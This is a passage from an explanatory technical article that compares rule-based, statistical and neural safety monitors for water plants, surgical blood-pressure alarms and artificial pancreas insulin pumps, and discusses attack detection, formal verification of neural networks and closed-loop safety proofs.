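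Results on other plants varied a lot. On WADI, a testbed for water distribution, the simple detectors caught 9 of 14 attacks and the network caught 8. On HAI, which models power generation and storage, the simple detectors caught 43 of 50 and the network caught 2. Another complex method, TABOR, caught 35, but only about 2% of its alarm time coincided with an attack. No method worked well on WDT, a second water distribution testbed, where the simple detectors caught 11 of 51 attacks and the best of three complex methods caught 9. Some of the WDT attacks, such as scanning the network for devices, don't affect the water, so a monitor that relies on process readings can't detect them.

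### One short equation per sensor

The four detectors check each signal separately, so an attacker can keep every reading within its own range and still make the readings contradict each other, for example by reporting a rising water level in a tank while no water flows in. Wolsing's dissertation describes this as an inherent weakness of the design. GeCo, which Wolsing and colleagues published in 2025, addresses this weakness by relating each sensor or actuator to up to three other signals in an equation. It tries sums and products of different signals, fits the coefficients to data from normal operation, and keeps the equation with the smallest error. For SWaT, it fitted about 1.8 million candidate equations.

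The water-tank equation mentioned earlier is, in full:

next level = 1.0 × level + 0.192 × inflow − 0.197 × outflow + 0.009

Suppose the level is 600 millimetres and the inflow and outflow meters both read 2.5. The predicted level one second later is 600 + 0.480 − 0.4925 + 0.009, which is almost exactly 600. An attacker then makes the level meter's reading rise by one millimetre every second. The first false reading is 601, so the error is about 1 millimetre. The next prediction starts from 601 and the meter reports 602, so the error is again about 1 millimetre. The error stays that size however far the reported level moves from the real one.

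One millimetre could be noise, so GeCo adds up the errors over time:

sum now = max(0, previous sum + error − allowance)

The allowance is the average error in normal operation plus one standard deviation, which usually keeps the sum close to zero. GeCo raises an alarm when the sum exceeds its highest training value multiplied by a safety factor, which is 1.42 for SWaT. If the allowance is 0.4 and the highest training sum was 4, the alarm threshold is 5.68. During the attack, the sum grows by 0.6 every second and passes the threshold after 10 seconds, when the reported level is only 10 millimetres too high.

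MinMax would be much slower, taking nearly six minutes to raise an alarm with the limits of 350 and 950 millimetres from the earlier example. In the meantime, a controller acting on the false reading might close the inlet valve and let the pump run the tank dry. Gradient might never raise an alarm. The real level changes by at most about half a millimetre a second with these flows, which puts Gradient's limits at about 1 millimetre a second, and sensor noise would widen them further.

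SWaT contains an attack of this kind on the tank's level meter, and GeCo caught it. The table shows how many attacks GeCo and three other methods caught on four datasets, with false alarms in brackets. BATADAL is a dataset of hourly readings for a municipal water network. The learned logical rules come from a program called Invariant, which searches the training data for statements that were always true, such as "if this valve is open, water is flowing".

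| Dataset | Attacks | GeCo | Four simple detectors | Neural network | Learned logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 36 | 31 (4) | 27 (18) | 27 (36) | 31 (182) |
| WADI | 14 | 11 (0) | 9 (8) | 9 (7) | 6 (2) |
| HAI | 50 | 45 (8) | 44 (4) | 13 (14) | 25 (12) |
| BATADAL | 14 | 14 (0) | 10 (4) | 2 (1) | 14 (865) |

GeCo caught 86% of the SWaT attacks with less than one false alarm a day. The simple detectors have 18 false alarms here instead of 23 because this study didn't count alarms within a minute of an attack. The learned logical rules caught as many SWaT attacks as GeCo but raised 182 false alarms on SWaT and 865 on BATADAL.

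Rules written by experts also did worse than GeCo. Wolsing and colleagues collected 63 such rules for SWaT from earlier publications. One requires the pumps that empty a tank to be off when its level is below 490 millimetres. They had to drop 16 rules that caused many false alarms and removed another 14 as duplicates. The remaining 33 caught 19 of the 36 attacks with 3 false alarms. Much of GeCo's advantage probably comes from covering more of the plant, since a program can fit an equation to every signal, while experts only write rules for the parts they have time to think about. An attacker would have to falsify many readings consistently to satisfy all the equations.

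### How far the plant results can be trusted

Wolsing and colleagues knew what the attacks looked like when they designed the simple detectors, and took their ideas partly from patterns in such datasets, where attacked readings often overshoot, freeze or jump. They also left out seven of SWaT's 51 signals, which departed from the patterns seen in training and might have caused many more false alarms. Other groups do the same, but an operator can't know in advance which sensors will start to behave differently. The same four detectors, with the same margin, did even better on HAI, which comes from a different kind of plant, and this partly answers the objection.

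Real attacks can be crude too. An intruder at a water plant in Florida raised the concentration of sodium hydroxide to about 100 times its normal level, which MinMax would detect immediately if the sensor readings were genuine. But an attacker who knows that a plant uses range detectors can stay within the ranges. Wolsing and colleagues say that the attacks in these datasets may be too easy, and that complex methods may still be useful against stealthier ones. BATADAL partly supports this concern, because the simple detectors missed four of its 14 attacks even though it contains no attacks on several signals at once.

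The competing methods may also have done badly because they were hard to set up. The neural network caught 2 of the 50 attacks on HAI in 2022, but 13 in the 2025 comparison, which was by largely the same researchers. On WADI it went from 8 to 9, matching the simple detectors. Invariant's developers reported catching all 14 attacks on WADI, but the version Wolsing and colleagues rebuilt caught 6. The difference could come from poor settings in the rebuilt version, generous scoring in the original, or both. This uncertainty makes the network's results on HAI and BATADAL weak evidence against neural networks in general. The SWaT comparison with twelve published methods is fairer in this respect because it uses the results their developers reported.

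GeCo was also tuned somewhat. Its safety factor was about 1.4 on three of the datasets but 8.02 on HAI, and an operator with no recorded attacks to test against would have had little reason to choose such a high value. But Wolsing and colleagues also ran GeCo with default settings on a simulated chemical plant, where it caught all five attacks without a false alarm.

Even a perfect score on these datasets wouldn't show that a monitor can predict hazards, because the labels mark when the plant was under attack, and not every attack is hazardous. Scanning a network, for example, endangers nobody. A tank can also stay far outside its normal level for some time after an attack ends. MinMax keeps sounding the alarm during this recovery, and these alarms are scored as false, although an operator would probably want to know. The studies also don't measure how much time an alarm leaves before a tank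 overflows or a pump breaks, whereas warning time was one of the main results in the artificial pancreas experiments. Simple detectors do make it easier to find the affected sensor, since each alarm belongs to a particular signal.

### Predicting low blood pressure

In the operating room, the monitored quantity is easier to connect to the hazard. Anaesthetics, blood loss and the surgery itself can lower a patient's blood pressure enough to damage the kidneys or heart. Doctors usually watch the mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and many treat a value below 65 mmHg as hypotension, or dangerously low pressure.

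The Hypotension Prediction Index, made by Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn them earlier. Its software analyses the shape of the pressure wave from an arterial catheter and produces a score from 0 to 100, with an alarm at 85. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers selected 23 features of the wave from more than 2.6 million possible combinations and designed the index to predict hypotension 5 to 15 minutes ahead.

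Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, describe the algorithm as based on logistic regression. In general, such a model does the work of a single unit in a neural network. It turns s, the weighted sum of the features, into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The index is therefore much closer to a simple formula than the networks in the insulin studies were. But it is a weighted sum of 23 wave features, which a doctor can't check in their head as they can a pressure threshold.

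### The dispute over the grey zone

When the developers of the Hypotension Prediction Index chose examples of patients who were not about to become hypotensive, they left out a "grey zone" of pressures between 65 and 75 mmHg. Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (2022) that this selection made current blood pressure look like a better predictor than it is, and that the index had probably benefited from the same bias.

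Suppose a hospital records 1,000 moments with a pressure between 65 and 75, and hypotension follows 300 of them. If researchers drop the other 700, every remaining reading in that range precedes hypotension. A model fitted to those data will treat any pressure below 75 as a near-certain sign that hypotension will follow. It will appear accurate if the researchers select the test data in the same way. In a real operation, about 70% of its alarms in that range would be false.

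The original accuracy figures look suspicious. *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics* (Wijeysundera, 2022), an editorial, points to a threshold that reportedly caught about 55% of hypotension cases 15 minutes ahead with no false alarms, which would mean that every patient who reached that score went on to develop hypotension. The editorial calls this "not impossible, but arguably unlikely", since sudden blood loss or a surgeon's movements can change blood pressure at any time.

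The developers and their co-authors replied with a new analysis, *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index* (Davies, Jian and colleagues, 2024), which acknowledges that the original validation excluded the grey zone. The ten authors, four of whom work for Edwards, pooled data from nine earlier studies and compared two methods. The original method works backwards from known episodes of hypotension, while the new one goes through each operation from the beginning, as a doctor would experience it.

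In the full analysis of 2,022 patients, the index's area under the curve (the chance that a moment before hypotension scores higher than another moment) fell from 0.957 with the old method to 0.923 with the new one. The old method had therefore overstated the index's accuracy, but not by much on this measure.

That result answers only part of the criticism. An area of 0.923 shows that the index predicts hypotension well, but the current blood pressure might predict it just as well. Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) argue in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* that the selection bias may have made the algorithm learn almost exclusively from mean arterial pressure, and they call for a new validation or a new model. If they are right, an ordinary pressure alarm should predict hypotension about as well as the index.

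### The index against a plain threshold

Rellum and colleagues tested this on 91 surgical patients in Amsterdam, who had 448 episodes of hypotension in total. The doctors couldn't see the index during the operations, so it didn't influence treatment. The researchers compared it with alarms at different pressure thresholds. They also tested waiting until an alarm condition had lasted 40 seconds, as the index's monitor does before showing a pop-up warning.

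| Alarm condition | Average warning | Episodes missed | Precision (share of alarms that are right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or more | 2.4 min | 1.1% | 31% |
| Pressure below 72 | 2.2 min | 0.8% | 27% |
| Pressure below 75 | 3.5 min | 3.0% | 20% |
| Index at 85 or more for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 1.1% | 56% |
| Pressure below 72 for 40 seconds | same as the index | 0.5% | 50% |

The index and the 72 mmHg threshold perform almost equally well, whether both alarms sound immediately or both wait for 40 seconds. Waiting raises the precision of each by more than 20 percentage points, while switching from the threshold to the index raises it by 4 to 6. Most of the pop-up warning's advantage over an ordinary pressure alarm therefore comes from a short delay, which any monitor could apply. However, the remaining difference favours the index, and Rellum and colleagues note that pressure alarms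 with such a delay aren't available to doctors yet.

Mulder and colleagues found a similar result in 100 patients in *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective* (2024). Precision was 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for a threshold of 72 mmHg, and they concluded that the threshold could replace the index.

Other studies suggest why the two are so similar. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* reports that in 33 patients, the index rose as the pressure fell, with a correlation of −0.91 and no time lag. When the pressure was 70 mmHg or lower, the index was above its alarm level 98% of the time.

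The link was even closer in intensive care patients with kidney failure whose blood was being filtered by a machine. In *Hypotension prediction index to predict hemodynamic instability related to renal replacement therapy*, the average pressure at the time of a correct alarm was 63.4 mmHg, so many of these patients already had the low blood pressure that the index is supposed to predict. The typical patient had 41 alarms an hour, 23 of them false. These patients weren't having surgery, so the numbers may not apply to the operating room.

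Some evidence suggests that the index adds information beyond the pressure itself. Rellum and colleagues found that patients with the same index could have quite different pressures, which may mean that the algorithm also responds to the shape of the wave. If so, the extra information made little difference to the alarms in their study.

Not every simple rule works, though. Rellum and colleagues also tested a method that extends the recent trend in a straight line:

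predicted pressure = 2 × pressure now − pressure one minute ago

If blood pressure is 72 now and was 80 a minute ago, the prediction is 64 and the alarm sounds. But blood pressure fluctuates, and a small rise just before a fall is enough to keep the prediction above 65. This rule missed more than half of the episodes, and a version that predicted five minutes ahead missed 96%.

The 72 mmHg threshold does well because the hazard is itself low blood pressure, and blood pressure usually passes through 72 on its way to 65. An overflowing tank is similar if the level meter is accurate. Insulin is different because insulin already in the body can cause low glucose an hour later, even if the present reading is normal. This may be why the medical guideline thresholds did clearly worse than the twelve rules, which also account for that insulin. A plain threshold also gives little warning. Two and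 a half minutes may be enough for an anaesthetist with a drug ready, but it would be far too short for an insulin pump.

### Do patients benefit?

Most early trials found less hypotension when doctors used the index. In *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021), Tsoumpa and colleagues randomly assigned 99 patients either to standard care or to treatment that started when the index reached 85. They measured how far the pressure fell below 65 mmHg, averaged over the operation. A patient who spends a tenth of the operation at 60 mmHg and the rest above 65 would average 0.5 mmHg. The median was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. Patients in the index group also had more periods of high blood pressure, which suggests that some of the treatment was excessive or unnecessary.

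A trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index with 214 patients found no benefit. Rellum and colleagues suggest that the index only helps if doctors act on enough of its alarms. In a larger trial at several hospitals, treatment guided by the index didn't significantly reduce kidney injury or other complications after surgery, according to NYSORA's *HPI*, an online summary for anaesthetists. The patients received more drugs to raise their blood pressure, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit to their kidneys.

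None of these trials shows whether the learned model is better than a threshold, because the control groups received standard care. Ordinary pressure alarms often sound at 65 mmHg, when hypotension has already begun, while an index of 85 corresponds to a pressure in the low seventies. Doctors who follow the index therefore start treatment earlier, and that alone could explain the reduction in hypotension. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of earlier treatment, a trial would have to use the same treatment plan in both groups, starting it at an index of 85 in one and at a pressure of 72 mmHg in the other, with the same 40-second delay.

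## What can be proved about each kind of monitor?

Engineers who say they have verified a monitor may mean they have checked that its code matches its rules, that the rules don't contradict each other or leave gaps, or that a pump or plant with this monitor stays out of hazardous states. Proving the last of these also requires a model of the pump or plant, and engineers have to establish that the model is right.

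A reader can check the twelve artificial pancreas rules for contradictions and gaps by hand. A program can now probably do a comparable check on a neural classifier as small as the one in the insulin studies, if someone writes down what to check. Proving that the patient stays safe is much harder with either kind of monitor, and no proof can show that the model of the patient is right.

### Checking the twelve rules

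Each rule becomes a single if-statement, so a reviewer can compare the code with the table line by line. The likely mistakes are simple ones, such as a reading in the wrong unit or a rate of change calculated over the wrong interval. A program can also test every case that the rules distinguish. The rules divide glucose at two values (the target and β₁₂) and insulin on board at eleven, and for both rates of change only the direction matters. Apart from readings exactly on a threshold, this gives 3 × 12 × 3 × 3 = 324 situations, or 1,296 with the four possible commands. Testing them all would take a computer a fraction of a second, but the tests could miss a bug that depends on something else, such as a missing reading.

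Correct code is little use if the rules contradict each other, as rules 9 and 10 can. Rule 9 forbids stopping insulin when glucose is above target and insulin on board is below β₉. Rule 10 requires stopping it when glucose is below β₁₂. Suppose the target is 110 mg/dl, β₉ is 2 units, and the fitting program has set β₁₂ to 120. At a glucose of 115 with 1 unit on board, stopping insulin breaks rule 9 and every other command breaks rule 10, so the monitor would raise an alarm whatever the controller did.

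Such a high β₁₂ is unlikely, since rule 10 is meant for very low glucose and the 2022 version of the rules fixes β₁₂ at 70, but the rules themselves do not prevent it. An engineer can add the condition that β₁₂ must not exceed the target. No other conflict is then possible, because no rule forbids increasing insulin when glucose is above the target, no rule forbids stopping insulin when glucose is below it, and no rule applies when glucose is exactly at the target. The controller therefore always has at least one permitted command.

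Gaps are just as easy to find. All the rules except rule 10 together cover 21 of the 72 combinations of situation and command, and each of those only when insulin on board is on the wrong side of a threshold. Many of the other 51 are harmless, such as stopping insulin when glucose is low. Some look less harmless:

| Situation | Command that no rule forbids | Why it may be a problem |
|---|---|---|
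| Glucose above target and rising, insulin on board low but rising | Decrease | Glucose may keep climbing. |
| Glucose just above target and falling fast, a lot of insulin on board | Increase | Glucose may fall far too low. |
| Glucose steady at 75, a lot of insulin on board | Increase | Rules 6 to 8 apply only if glucose is falling, and rule 10 only below β₁₂. |
| Glucose steady at 250, little insulin on board | Decrease | Glucose may stay high. |

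The first gap looks like an oversight. Rule 3 forbids decreasing insulin in the same situation when glucose is falling, even though a decrease is less worrying then than when glucose is rising. Rule 9 may forbid stopping insulin here, but a 95% cut in the flow would still count only as a decrease.

The gaps for steady glucose might be hard to notice in a simulation. If a simulator calculates glucose to many decimal places, successive values are almost never equal, so the rules for rising or falling glucose nearly always apply. But a real sensor that reports whole numbers often gives the same reading twice in a row.

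Doctors would have to judge whether any of these gaps matters. In the experiment described earlier, a simulated attacker who acted only when no rule's conditions held caused no hazards, which suggests that the gaps are not easy to exploit. But a reader can find all of them in the table without running a simulation. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can find them automatically. An engineer can use it to search for a glucose and insulin state in which all four commands break a rule, and it either returns one or proves that none exists.

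### Why a neural network is harder to check

The multilayer perceptron that Zhou and colleagues compared with their rules in 2021 had layers of 256 and 128 units. If the 384 units are all ReLUs (rectified linear units), the most common kind, each one outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. Once it is known which units are on, the network reduces to one linear formula, which is easy to check. But there are 2³⁸⁴ possible on-off patterns, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵.

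Most of these patterns can never occur, because the network has so few inputs. Suppose it takes the same four quantities as the rules, and the verifier deals with each command separately. Each unit in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, and 256 such boundaries can divide a four-dimensional space into at most about 178 million pieces. The second layer can divide each piece into at most about 11 million smaller ones. That leaves at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ patterns, which is far fewer than 10¹¹⁵ but still too many to check one by one.

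Verifiers use bounding and branching to avoid listing every activation pattern. Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x if x is positive, and a second outputs −x if x is negative. Each outputs 0 otherwise, and the final output is their sum. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a verifier first bounds each unit. Each can reach 1, so a simple upper bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then branches by splitting the inputs into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit is off and the output is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit is off and the output is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, which completes the proof. In a larger network, good bounds show whether many units are on or off, so the verifier branches only where the bounds are too loose.

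Someone first has to state the property to prove. For the pancreas classifier, it might be that the score for "unsafe" exceeds the score for "safe" whenever glucose is between 40 and 110 and falling, insulin on board is between 2 and 10 units and rising, and the command is to increase insulin. This is rule 6 with limits on the readings. A verifier can show that the network obeys the rule everywhere in that range, or return a reading for which it doesn't. It can't show that the network is right in situations that no stated property covers.

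In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network. The problem is hard because ReLU networks can represent logic puzzles with many conditions such as "a or b or not c", where each letter is 0 (false) or 1 (true). A ReLU that calculates c − a − b outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such unit for each condition, and more units to ensure that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the outputs add up to zero only for a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

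### What verifiers can do in 2026

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks people want to check are often much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool in this annual competition settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The table shows the best result on four sets of networks.

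| Networks | ReLUs per network | Inputs | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 128 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | up to 700 | up to 100 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Image classifiers | 1,750 | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |

Progress is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks. When Katz and colleagues checked them in 2017, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three different tools settled all 186 questions within the time limit.

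The competition didn't include the pancreas classifier, but with 384 units and a few inputs, it is much closer in size to the ACAS Xu networks than to the image classifiers, so it can very probably be verified. How long a check takes also depends on how the network was trained and which property the engineer chooses. The general claim that neural networks are too complex to verify no longer holds for a network of this size.

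A verifier's answer isn't always right. The competition's fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while a real network rounds its calculations, so a reading very close to the boundary can come out as "safe" on one computer and "unsafe" on another. An engineer can allow for this by proving the property with some margin. Rounding affects rules less, since a single comparison involves far less arithmetic than a network with tens of thousands of weights.

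Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding tool. It settled 3,108 questions with no recorded errors. However, Vibecheck is a program that checks networks, not a machine-checked proof about control software. Its competition record is strong evidence that it works, but a hidden bug could still make it accept a false property. To address this, Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

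### Readable models can be hard to check too

The twelve rules are easy to check mainly because they involve few quantities and thresholds. A single decision tree is also easy to check, because each path through it gives one answer for a simple range of readings, and a program can check the paths one by one. But many learned models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. These models can be hard to check even if each tree is small enough to read at a glance, because 100 trees with 8 end points each have up to 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of end points.

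Tree ensembles can represent the same logic puzzles as ReLU networks. For the condition "a or b or not c", a small tree checks up to three variables and outputs 1 if the condition holds. With one tree for each of 500 conditions, the total can reach 500 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. So in the worst case, checking a large ensemble is as hard as checking a neural network.

Even a plain list of rules can be this hard to check for gaps. Suppose the list has one rule for each condition of the puzzle, and each rule raises an alarm when its condition fails. Any situation that raises no alarm is then a solution, so searching for a gap in the list means solving the puzzle.

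Like networks, rules are much easier to check when they have few inputs. The 100 trees contain 700 thresholds. If these are spread evenly over four quantities, they divide the possible readings into at most 176⁴ boxes, or about 960 million, which a computer can go through. With the 51 signals of the SWaT water testbed, just one threshold per signal gives 2⁵¹ boxes, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. The thousands of rules that a program may extract from plant data could therefore be much harder to check for gaps than the twelve insulin rules or a small network with five inputs.

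### Glucose networks that failed simple checks

A network that can be checked may still fail the check. *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) tested networks that predict glucose an hour ahead from the past 30 minutes of glucose and insulin values. The test was for a very basic property, that more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose if everything else stays the same. These networks are predictors for a controller, not monitors, but a neural classifier learns from the same kind of data.

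There was reason to doubt that the networks had learned this. People with type 1 diabetes take large doses of insulin just before meals, and the meals then raise their glucose. A network that receives insulin data but no meal data may learn that insulin raises glucose.

To test the property, the researchers gave two copies of the network identical inputs, except that one insulin value was up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A solver calculated the largest possible difference between the two predictions. If the second copy can never predict a higher glucose than the first, the network has the property.

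Two of the three networks failed. In the worst case, an extra 0.1 units of insulin raised the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dl. One counterexample used glucose readings from a real patient, which fell from 81 to 43 mg/dl within half an hour. The network predicted a glucose of 181 mg/dl when the insulin dose 15 minutes earlier was 0.21 units, and 208 mg/dl when it was 0.31 units. A controller that relied on this network might respond to dangerously low glucose by giving more insulin.

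The failures occurred with real patient data as well as strange inputs. When Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories from a clinical trial, the worst violations were almost as large. They had removed stretches of data in which a recorded meal fell between the inputs and the predicted value, so meals can explain the result only if some went unrecorded or if earlier meals still had an effect. The usual accuracy test did not detect the problem.

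The third network passed because its design made failure impossible. Its first layer processed glucose and insulin separately. During training, the program kept every weight on the insulin inputs at zero or below and every later weight on the path to the output at zero or above, so more insulin can never raise the prediction. The constraint had almost no effect on accuracy. The typical error was 46 mg/dl, compared with 46 and 47 for the networks without it. None of the three was very accurate, since assuming that glucose would stay the same gave an error of 56.

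The same method could work for a neural monitor, but the network would need a separate output for each hazard. More insulin on board makes low glucose more likely and high glucose less likely, so a single "unsafe" score should rise with insulin in some situations and fall in others.

In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues worked on an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. As evidence, they trained a network with 22 units on simulated patients to predict glucose over the next 30 minutes. Its typical error was 3 mg/dl, well under their limit of 12. They then listed properties that any sound prediction should respect, for example that glucose can't jump too far in five minutes and that a large meal raises it. The network violated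 every property when they checked it over the full range of the data.

The researchers then narrowed the properties by trial and error until some of them held. For example, if glucose had been exactly 180 mg/dl for the past hour and the patient had just eaten a 20-gram meal, the network always predicted a value above 200. This was no longer guaranteed when they let the past readings vary between 180 and 183. A larger network with layers of 128 and 64 units satisfied some properties that the small one violated, but failed some that the small one had satisfied.

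Adjusting a property until the network passes largely defeats the purpose of checking it, because the final limits then depend on what the network does rather than on what a patient needs. Bagheri and colleagues acknowledge that choosing limits requires doctors. Their work is more useful as a demonstration that a network with a small average error can still make basic mistakes.

Small networks can also be slow to check. The researchers needed 16 days to check one property of the larger network, which had 36 inputs, many more than the pancreas classifier would need. That check predates the 2026 competition, so a current tool might be much faster. LSTMs are harder to check because their units don't simply switch on and off. In 2023 the researchers knew of no LSTM verifier that could handle a broad range of properties. The tool that won in 2026 accepts LSTMs, but the competition's published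 benchmarks don't include any.

### Can a monitor keep the patient or plant out of hazard?

The checks so far cover only the monitor. A closed-loop proof covers the monitor, the controller and the patient or plant together, and shows that no hazard can occur. The twelve rules have no such proof, and a controller could obey all of them and still cause harm. For example, when glucose is 130, which is above the target, no rule stops the controller from increasing insulin at every step, however much is already in the body. Once glucose drops below 110, the rules may block further increases and eventually require the pump to stop. By then the patient may already have far too much insulin in the body, which the pump cannot remove.

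The proof would also have to cover the monitor's corrections. In the 2021 experiments, the correction for too little insulin was a fixed maximum dose, repeated until the alarms stopped. This may explain some of the new hazards the corrections caused.

Fitting the thresholds to data doesn't prove that the rule will catch new hazardous runs either. The threshold β₆ is chosen to catch the hazardous runs in that data and isn't derived from equations for the patient's body.

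For a simple plant, an engineer can derive the threshold instead of fitting it. The water tank from earlier has its rim at 900 millimetres. Suppose the inflow can raise the level by at most 0.48 millimetres a second, the valve takes up to 30 seconds to close, and the monitor checks the level every second. If the monitor closes the valve whenever the level is above 885 millimetres, the tank can't overflow. In the worst case, the level is exactly 885 at one check and 885.48 at the next. The valve then starts to close, and the level rises by at most another 30 × 0.48 = 14.4 millimetres, to 899.88.

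This rule looks like one with a fitted threshold, but its threshold comes with a proof. The range detector's learned limit of 950, by contrast, is above the rim. The proof has assumptions, and the monitor can check some of them as it runs. For example, if the level rises by a millimetre in one second, either the inflow is greater than the engineer assumed or the meter is wrong, and the monitor can raise an alarm for that reason alone. It can't detect a meter stuck at 600 while the tank fills unless it compares the reading with the flows.

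A barrier function extends the same idea to more complicated systems by assigning a number to every state. The number must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every hazardous one, and when it is zero, the system's motion must not take it lower. A system that meets these conditions cannot reach a hazardous state. For the tank, a suitable number is the distance from the water to the rim, minus how far the water can still rise while the valve closes.

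For many systems nobody can write down a barrier function by hand, so researchers train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to act as one. The certificate counts as proof only after a verifier confirms that it meets the conditions, and training often produces certificates that don't. The 2026 competition included 12 questions about neural certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, and only half of the certificates were valid.

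*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking a certificate while the system is running. Checking it everywhere in advance takes a lot of computation because the number of points to check grows quickly with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, there are a trillion points to check, while the path the system actually takes may pass only a few hundred of them. At each step, the monitor calculates all the states the system could reach within a certain time, whatever the controller does within its limits. If any of these states is unsafe, the monitor checks the certificate on the nearby part of the boundary between safe and unsafe states. If the certificate fails there, the monitor switches to a backup.

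The test used a simulated satellite approaching another one. A full check of a certificate with 8 layers of 16 units had not finished after two hours. The running monitor needed less than 16 milliseconds a step on average, within the satellite's control interval of 100 milliseconds. It found a fault in that certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. The certificate was therefore invalid, although many runs never came near the faulty part.

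This approach would be much less convenient for an insulin pump. Henzinger and colleagues still rely on a model of the system to predict which states it can reach, and they point out that a backup may act too late if the system is already close to the boundary. An insulin monitor would have to predict hours ahead and allow for every meal the patient might eat in that time. The region of possible states would then be very large, and the monitor might raise an alarm almost constantly.

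### A proof for an artificial pancreas, and its model

The most complete closed-loop proof among these examples belongs to a controller, not a monitor. Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, designed one that keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl, even if the patient eats without telling it. Their proof describes the patient by three equations, known as the Bergman minimal model:

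G′ = −S·G − X·(G + G_b) + D

X′ = −P₂·X + P₃·I

I′ = −n·(I + I_b) + u/V

G is how far glucose is above its resting level G_b, X is the current effect of insulin on glucose, and I is how far insulin in the blood is above its resting level I_b. D is glucose from meals, and u is the flow from the pump. The other letters are constants that differ between patients. In the first equation, glucose returns to its resting level by itself, falls faster when insulin is acting, and rises after a meal.

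The proof works by contradiction. Suppose glucose reaches 180 for the first time. The controller is designed so that insulin is acting at nearly full strength by then. If that effect outweighs the largest meal the proof allows, glucose must be falling at that moment, so it can't cross 180. At 70, glucose must instead be rising. The controller has stopped the pump by then, so the body's own tendency to return glucose to its resting level has to outweigh whatever insulin is still acting. Similar arguments show that insulin in the blood and its effect on glucose follow the controller's targets closely enough for the proof to hold.

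Singh and colleagues turn these requirements into six inequalities. If all six hold, the proof covers every patient whose constants lie within the stated ranges and every meal up to the stated size, a guarantee that no accuracy score for a monitor can provide.

However, the inequalities look hard to satisfy. At the lower limit, an average patient's glucose returns to its resting level only slowly, so the controller must keep the effect of leftover insulin very small. That limits how quickly it may change its targets. A rough calculation with the published average values suggests that one inequality fails if glucose rises from 125 towards 180 by more than about half a milligram per decilitre a minute. Many meals raise it faster. If the calculation is right, the controller's good results in simulation after ordinary meals don't follow from the theorem, though they are still evidence that it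 works well.

Those results also depend on the model. When simulated patients followed the three equations, glucose stayed between 70 and 180 throughout 300 three-day runs with varying constants and meals. Singh and colleagues then tried the same controller on a more realistic simulator with 13 state variables and six virtual patients. On days with three meals, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time and above 180 the rest of the time. Anything above 90% is good by clinical standards, but the controller was supposed to guarantee that glucose always stayed in range.

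The proof holds for a patient described by three equations, but the patients in the second simulator were more complicated. In the simple model, for example, insulin goes straight from the pump into the blood, while a real pump delivers it under the skin, and it takes time to reach the blood. Singh and colleagues plan to include this delay and extend the proof to the larger model in future work.

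Even that would only replace one model with a better one. A real patient may be ill, exercise, or respond to insulin differently in the morning and at night, and only measurements can show how far any set of equations still applies. The tank's proof has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Every step is correct, but the proof assumes that the valve closes in 30 seconds. If the valve rusts and takes 40 seconds, the water can rise to 904.68 millimetres and overflow the tank.

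## What can testing show, and what happens when conditions change?

When engineers can't derive a threshold from equations, they have to choose it from data. Statistics can then put a limit on the monitor's miss rate, such as 1% of hazards. This takes about 300 hazardous runs for one learned threshold and about 1,800 for twelve. A method called conformal prediction can give a neural classifier a comparable guarantee. But both guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and neither protects a patient whose sensor gives wrong readings.

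### How many runs a threshold needs

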